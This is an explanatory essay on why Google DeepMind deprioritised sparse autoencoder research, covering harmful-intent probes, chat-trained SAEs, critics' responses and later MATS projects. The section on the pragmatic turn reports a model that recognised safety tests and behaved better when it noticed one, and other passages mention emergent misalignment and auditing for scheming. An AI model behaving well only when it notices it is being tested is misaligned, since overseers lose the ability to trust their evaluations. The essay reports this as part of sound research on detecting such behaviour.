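The linear probes had an AUC of 1.0 on both the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. Probes on a single latent were much worse and could not fit even the training data. Adding latents closed most of the gap, which took about 20 latents according to the post's summary but five or more according to its detailed results. These k-sparse probes were nearly perfect on new examples of the kind they were trained on, but noticeably worse on the OOD set. They lost more performance than the linear probes when the data changed, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

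The choice of latents does not seem to explain this, because the team got similar results whether it selected them by the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless prompts or by an L1-penalised regression.

Another experiment removed the limit on the number of latents. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction â instead of the original activation. Because the reconstruction is a sum of decoder directions, such a probe amounts to a weighted sum over every latent that fires:

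w · â + b = (w · d₁) f₁ + (w · d₂) f₂ + … + (w · dₙ) fₙ + constant

Here w and b are the probe's direction and constant, dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and fᵢ is its strength. Compared with probes on the raw activations, these probes lost the following amounts of AUC:

| SAE | Training | Test, same distribution | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
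| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The OOD score falls by 0.048, from about 0.999 to about 0.951. The probe on raw activations wrongly ranks a random pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt about once in 1,000 pairs, and the probe on reconstructions does so about once in 20. The team concludes that the SAE discards information relevant to harmful intent. That is likely, but the team trained a new probe on the reconstructions, and this probe may have learned a direction that generalises less well. Applying the original probe to the reconstructions would have distinguished between these two explanations.

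Because the baseline was nearly perfect, an SAE probe could at best have tied with it, and the experiment provides little evidence about tasks on which linear probes struggle. A tie would still have encouraged the team, which was willing to count a close result from a sufficiently different method as a success.

Smith and colleagues say they can't extrapolate confidently to every out-of-distribution setting, but they cite one result on a related safety problem. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared probes for detecting deceptive behaviour, linear probes again did better than SAE probes.

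### Training SAEs on conversations

The team worried that its training data had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. For the original Gemma Scope release, it had trained them by running web text, formatted as user messages, through the chat model. The data included none of the model's own replies, so the SAEs might have lacked latents for things that mostly occur in conversations.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) had already provided evidence that this matters, from a study of the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Earlier researchers had found that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends largely on one direction, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M,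 a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had a width of 32,768 and were trained on 400 million tokens.

On chat data, the chat-trained SAE did only modestly better than the web-text SAE on the standard measures. It explained 81% of the variance in activations, compared with 75%, and its loss recovered was 96%, compared with 95%. The difference was much larger for refusal, where it took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat-trained one. The most important latents in the chat-trained SAE fired at the end of harmful requests, while one of the most important in the web-text SAE fired on line breaks in text about chemistry.

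The researchers also removed the direction of one latent from the model's activations at every layer and checked whether the model stopped refusing. The chat-trained SAE's best latent worked slightly better than the refusal direction, though they did not measure the side effects. They suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE of this size to learn a latent for them.

The text used to train the SAE mattered more than which version of the model the activations came from. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. But these results come from one small model, with a single SAE for each combination of text and model version.

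Kissane and colleagues had hoped that researchers could train an SAE once and use it for any task, but they came to think this was unlikely. If every field needs its own SAE, training one is harder to justify. A simpler method had also found the direction they were looking for, using 64 pairs of labelled prompts. The experiment shows how to improve an SAE for a known purpose, but not that this works better than starting from labels.

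For the harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped about equally. According to the team's summary, fine-tuning closed about half the gap between SAE probes and linear probes. It recovered less of what was lost in reconstruction, reducing the OOD loss by only 0.009, or about a fifth.

The team tried resetting some latents before fine-tuning, so that they could learn new concepts, and mixing the probes' training prompts into the SAE's data. Neither made a significant difference to OOD performance. Resetting latents could also make the SAE less interpretable, perhaps because the replacements had little time to train. The team suspects that its test was too noisy to distinguish between similar training methods. It recommends taking an SAE trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning it on a small amount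 of chat data, which takes less compute than training a new one.

### Four explanations for the failure

Smith and colleagues describe three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples and fails even on new examples from the same datasets. Spurious correlations hold throughout the original datasets but fail elsewhere, as the question marks that separated Alpaca from HarmBench would have. The true signal holds everywhere. The k-sparse probes did well on new examples from the original datasets, so noise was not their main problem. They seem to have relied more on spurious correlations than the linear probes did.

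The team offers four possible reasons. The first is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. If so, even a perfect SAE would need many latents to represent it, and a sparse probe would have to leave most of them out.

The second and third are about the quality of the SAEs. Their latents may represent the right concepts inaccurately, or some of the necessary directions may be missing. Suppose the harmful training prompts are mostly about weapons and hacking, and the OOD prompts include fraud. A probe could do well in training by using latents for weapons and hacking, but if the SAE has no usable latent for intent to cause harm, the probe has nothing to use that carries over to fraud.

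Finally, an SAE may represent spurious patterns just as well as the true signal. An accurate latent for question marks is not a flaw in the SAE, but it does not make the probe more likely to use a latent for violence instead. Removing unsuitable latents by hand might help, but the team had in effect already done so when it used latents to clean the data.

These explanations have different consequences for SAEs. If the latents are inaccurate or incomplete, better training might solve the problem. If harmful intent is not among the model's basic concepts, an SAE could work as designed and still fail to isolate what a safety monitor needs. Smith and colleagues regard this as a possible fundamental problem with the method. They also consider that people may define harmful intent too loosely for any small set of concepts to match, but that would make it surprising that linear probes transferred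 so well to other datasets.

The team guesses that several of these causes contributed. In the reconstruction experiment, the probes could draw on every active latent and still lost accuracy on the OOD set, so the complexity of the concept can't be the whole explanation. Because a perfect reconstruction would have preserved their accuracy, at least part of the failure probably comes from what these particular SAEs leave out.

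One commenter on the post thought the test measured the wrong thing. A model may have its own concept that resembles harmful intent but doesn't match the definition behind the labels. An SAE that found this concept would score worse than a probe trained on the labels, even though it described the model more accurately. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a better test of whether SAEs help us understand the model. But a developer who wants to catch harmful requests needs to detect the labelled concept, and a probe already does that with little compute.

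### From negative results to new priorities

Many researchers had thought that SAEs, with some more work, would make most other interpretability tasks easier. In explaining the decision, Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were such a large advance, convincing cases where they beat simpler methods should have been easier to find. The 113-dataset study and the work on unlearning and steering had mostly found the reverse, and the few fair wins involved unusual settings. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to change the field soon, and perhaps never would.

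A very large investment in SAEs made sense if the results might be transformative. Since that now looked less likely, the team speculated that the field had invested too much. This judgement is about the value of additional work on SAEs, and it is compatible with SAEs being useful.

The team kept SAEs as a tool and was particularly hopeful about using them to investigate strange behaviour in models. It said that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and it welcomed work on known problems. It cited Matryoshka SAEs as a small change that had made real progress on absorption. It wanted fewer projects that only improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, and more that identified a flaw, explained it and checked that a change had removed it. Cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality also seemed worthwhile to the team. It said it might return to SAE research if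 the main problems became more tractable.

The change had begun before this test. In spring 2024, Google DeepMind used SAEs to analyse steering vectors. Vectors built from SAE latents sometimes worked better than the originals, but at other times the team struggled to match the originals' performance. The MATS page on Neel Nanda's stream dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024. The early 2025 results therefore quantified doubts that at least one of the team's leaders already had.

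### From a few tasks to a general conclusion

The inference depends on how independent the failures are. Detecting harmful intent, classifying examples from 113 datasets, removing biology knowledge and steering towards named topics all start with a concept researchers already know. If SAEs are poorly suited to known concepts in general, these failures all reflect the same weakness.

An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher starts with a 30% belief that SAEs are transformative. If they are, each test has a 50% chance of a negative result, and if they aren't, the chance is 90%. After four independent negative results, the belief should fall to

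0.3 × 0.5⁴ / (0.3 × 0.5⁴ + 0.7 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 4%

If the four tests all reveal the same weakness and so count as one, the belief should fall only to

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19%

The amount of independent evidence lies somewhere between these cases. The groups used different methods and measured different things, but most relied on Gemma models and the Gemma Scope SAEs, so a flaw in those SAEs could affect several results.

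Still, the tests were a fair check of the claim the team was rejecting, that sparse autoencoders make everything in interpretability easier. If that were true, they should help with known concepts too. Researchers had also predicted specific advantages, such as better performance with scarce or shifted data, and those predictions mostly failed. The results provide much less evidence about searches for unknown concepts.

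Its conclusion also covered transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or models. The harmful-intent experiment tested neither. The team later wrote that it had found both had similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs. This is plausible because all three learn sparse dictionaries without labels, but in March 2025 there was less published evidence against transcoders and crosscoders than against SAEs.

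It is harder to check whether the field over-invested in SAEs, because nobody knows the right level of investment. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, part of a survey of AI safety research in 2025, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers were working on sparse dictionaries. In early 2024, MATS's managers had estimated that roughly 500 people worked in technical AI safety. The two figures come from different years and may count different people, but they suggest that a noticeable share of the field was working on SAEs and related methods even after the DeepMind post.

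### Other researchers' responses

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had used SAEs to look for a model's hidden goal, agreed with part of the reassessment when commenting on the post by Smith and colleagues. He realised that many people had seen SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, and he thought they had good reason to be disappointed. He had never relied on this hope and was content to treat SAEs as a form of clustering loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. In his view, if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

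He disagreed about where its value lies. He attributed only about 35% to finding unanticipated problems. He thought most of the rest would come from controlling how a model reaches its answers when no available data separate the wanted reasoning from the unwanted. In one experiment, similar to SAEBench's SCR test, he and his colleagues used latents to remove gender information from a classifier of professions. They did this without the examples labelled for gender alone that a linear probe for gender would have needed.

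Marks identified a kind of known-concept task that the negative results did not cover. His evidence was weaker than his argument, because deleting certain words from the text worked well on the same task. Another commenter doubted that the situation would often arise, since a developer willing to put effort into interpretability could instead collect better data.

Lee Sharkey, who had co-written the first of the 2023 papers and whose MATS stream had helped produce the meta-SAE work, turned to attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. He discussed the method in a June 2025 interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025).

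Suppose a layer doubles the first number of its input and triples the second. One component could double the first number and ignore the second, while another triples the second and ignores the first. The sum of the two components is exactly the original layer. On the input (1, 0), the first component alone returns the right answer, (2, 0), so a researcher can set the other aside.

An SAE always leaves part of the activation unexplained, whereas these components should add up to the whole model. A component can also span several layers, which is difficult for an SAE trained on a single layer. But even if the components add up exactly, each one may not be meaningful, just as an SAE can reconstruct activations well without each latent being meaningful.

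In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey argues that the wave of research that began around 2022 is in crisis because it can't explain a growing number of anomalies. Parameter decomposition is an alternative that calls some of that wave's basic assumptions into question, but he describes it as a set of early ideas that do not yet amount to a third wave. Sharkey and the DeepMind team both moved away from SAEs, but in nearly opposite directions. DeepMind turned to simpler methods and practical tests, while Sharkey looked for a better way to take a model apart completely.

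Others continued to work on SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's studies of L0 and artificial data fit the DeepMind team's request for research that explains specific flaws. Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAEs as steering tools, although prompting still worked better in their results too. Nanda also co-authored a 2025 paper, listed in Shallow Review, on correcting errors in crosscoders that compare a model before and after chat training. He evidently still helped repair related tools when a question called for them, even though he gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

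### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team explained its wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up its goal of almost completely reverse-engineering models and now started from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team argued that each project should have a proxy task, a measurable test on today's models that tracks progress towards the real goal. It also advised researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and to turn to complex ones only when those fail.

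SAEs are the main cautionary example. The team says it made "significant tactical errors" by spending much of 2024 on improving reconstruction and sparsity. Both measures improved, but it was never clear how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team says it learned little about the value of SAEs in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and far more once it tried them on tasks.

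The statement also cites Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

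Harmful intent is another known concept, so the test adds little evidence about whether SAEs are useful for discovery. The statement says SAEs are powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. It also mentions a counterexample from classification. SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though they were outperformed on English-only text.

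Critics of the new strategy worry that such tests exclude valuable research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that requiring researchers to beat methods that ignore a model's internals favours work that passes the test, which may not be the work that produces understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind statement argued that asking every project for a practical purpose may discourage the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

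Google DeepMind accepts that curiosity-driven research may occasionally produce much larger breakthroughs and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. It recommends about two weeks of free exploration before researchers look for a way to test what they have found. The test can measure understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks they know why a model behaves deceptively could predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. This answers part of the objection, since an SAE could pass such a test without being the best classifier, but it doesn't help with ideas that need years before they lead to testable predictions.

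### Gemma Scope 2

Later that month, the same team released its largest set of SAEs so far. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), published on 19 December, presents the release as a way to speed up safety research by others. The release covers every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models with SAEs and transcoders. The models come in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that fundamental research on such tools remains a lower priority, but that the team hopes they will be useful to the community.

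*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) applies several lessons from the earlier research. Its chat SAEs start from the base models' SAEs and continue training on replies written by the chat models, much as the harmful-intent work had recommended. Its attention SAEs use the joined outputs of all heads, as Kissane and Krzyzanowski's did in their MATS project. Training also penalised latents that fire too often and used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption.

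The sparsity penalty aims at a chosen number of active latents, L. If m latents are active, it adds

λ × (2 / L) × (m − L)²

to the loss. With L = 50, having 60 active latents costs 4λ and having 70 costs 16λ, and having only 30 costs 16λ as well. An SAE trained this way can't improve its score by becoming ever sparser.

The choice of target L0 still matters. Google DeepMind recommends SAEs with an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes, and its least sparse versions reach about 150. All of these are below the L0 of around 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for two other models. Their estimate may not apply to Gemma 3 or to SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, but it gives anyone using the recommended settings a reason to check whether the L0 is too low.

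McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that a full set of SAEs is expensive to train compared with probes or steering vectors. Publishing one set for everyone spreads that cost. The release is consistent with the March decision because a tool that is only moderately useful can be worth having when someone else has already paid to train it.

### What fellows studied next

By 2025, Nanda's advice to applicants and the team's priorities had both moved away from SAE projects. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises his new position as a more modest hope that interpretability can recover most of a model's concepts most of the time, with other safety methods filling the gaps.

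The DeepMind statement describes several MATS projects that show the kind of work he now favours. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang studied how to stop a model from learning an unwanted cue present in every training example. They could not change the data, so their problem was close to the one Marks had described. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. This prevented, for instance, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more widely.

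Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared ordinary language models with versions trained to reason at length. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied that word, the ordinary model continued reasonably well. They then built a hybrid in which the ordinary model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The resulting paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, still used an SAE, but with only 15 latents.

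SAEs played a larger part in a project by Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso on why models hallucinate. They found some latents that fired on people or things the model could recall facts about, and others that fired on those it could not. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer to a question it would otherwise have declined, or decline a simple question it could answer. Google DeepMind values the project mainly as evidence that SAEs can reveal something nobody was looking for. Jiang and Sun's work on searching datasets, also from MATS, uses SAEs for the same kind of discovery.

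Other streams took different approaches. Jack Lindsey, who leads an Anthropic team, supervised Christina Lu's MATS project on what makes a chatbot behave like an assistant. The project began without a clear goal. After a month or two, the researchers used principal component analysis, a method far older than SAEs, to find a direction that seemed to represent the assistant character. Only then did they turn to practical questions, such as whether strengthening this direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. On his MATS page, Lee Sharkey asks fellows in his London stream for projects informed by parameter decomposition or related ideas.

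Many early SAE projects used GPT-2 Small, two-layer models or artificial data. The DeepMind statement says such projects must now meet a higher standard, because findings in very small models may not carry over to the most capable ones. It says SAE research is still welcome if it has a clear test, such as whether an SAE helps auditors find evidence that a model is scheming. But it warns newcomers that many people already work on SAEs and that they could have more impact by studying reasoning models.
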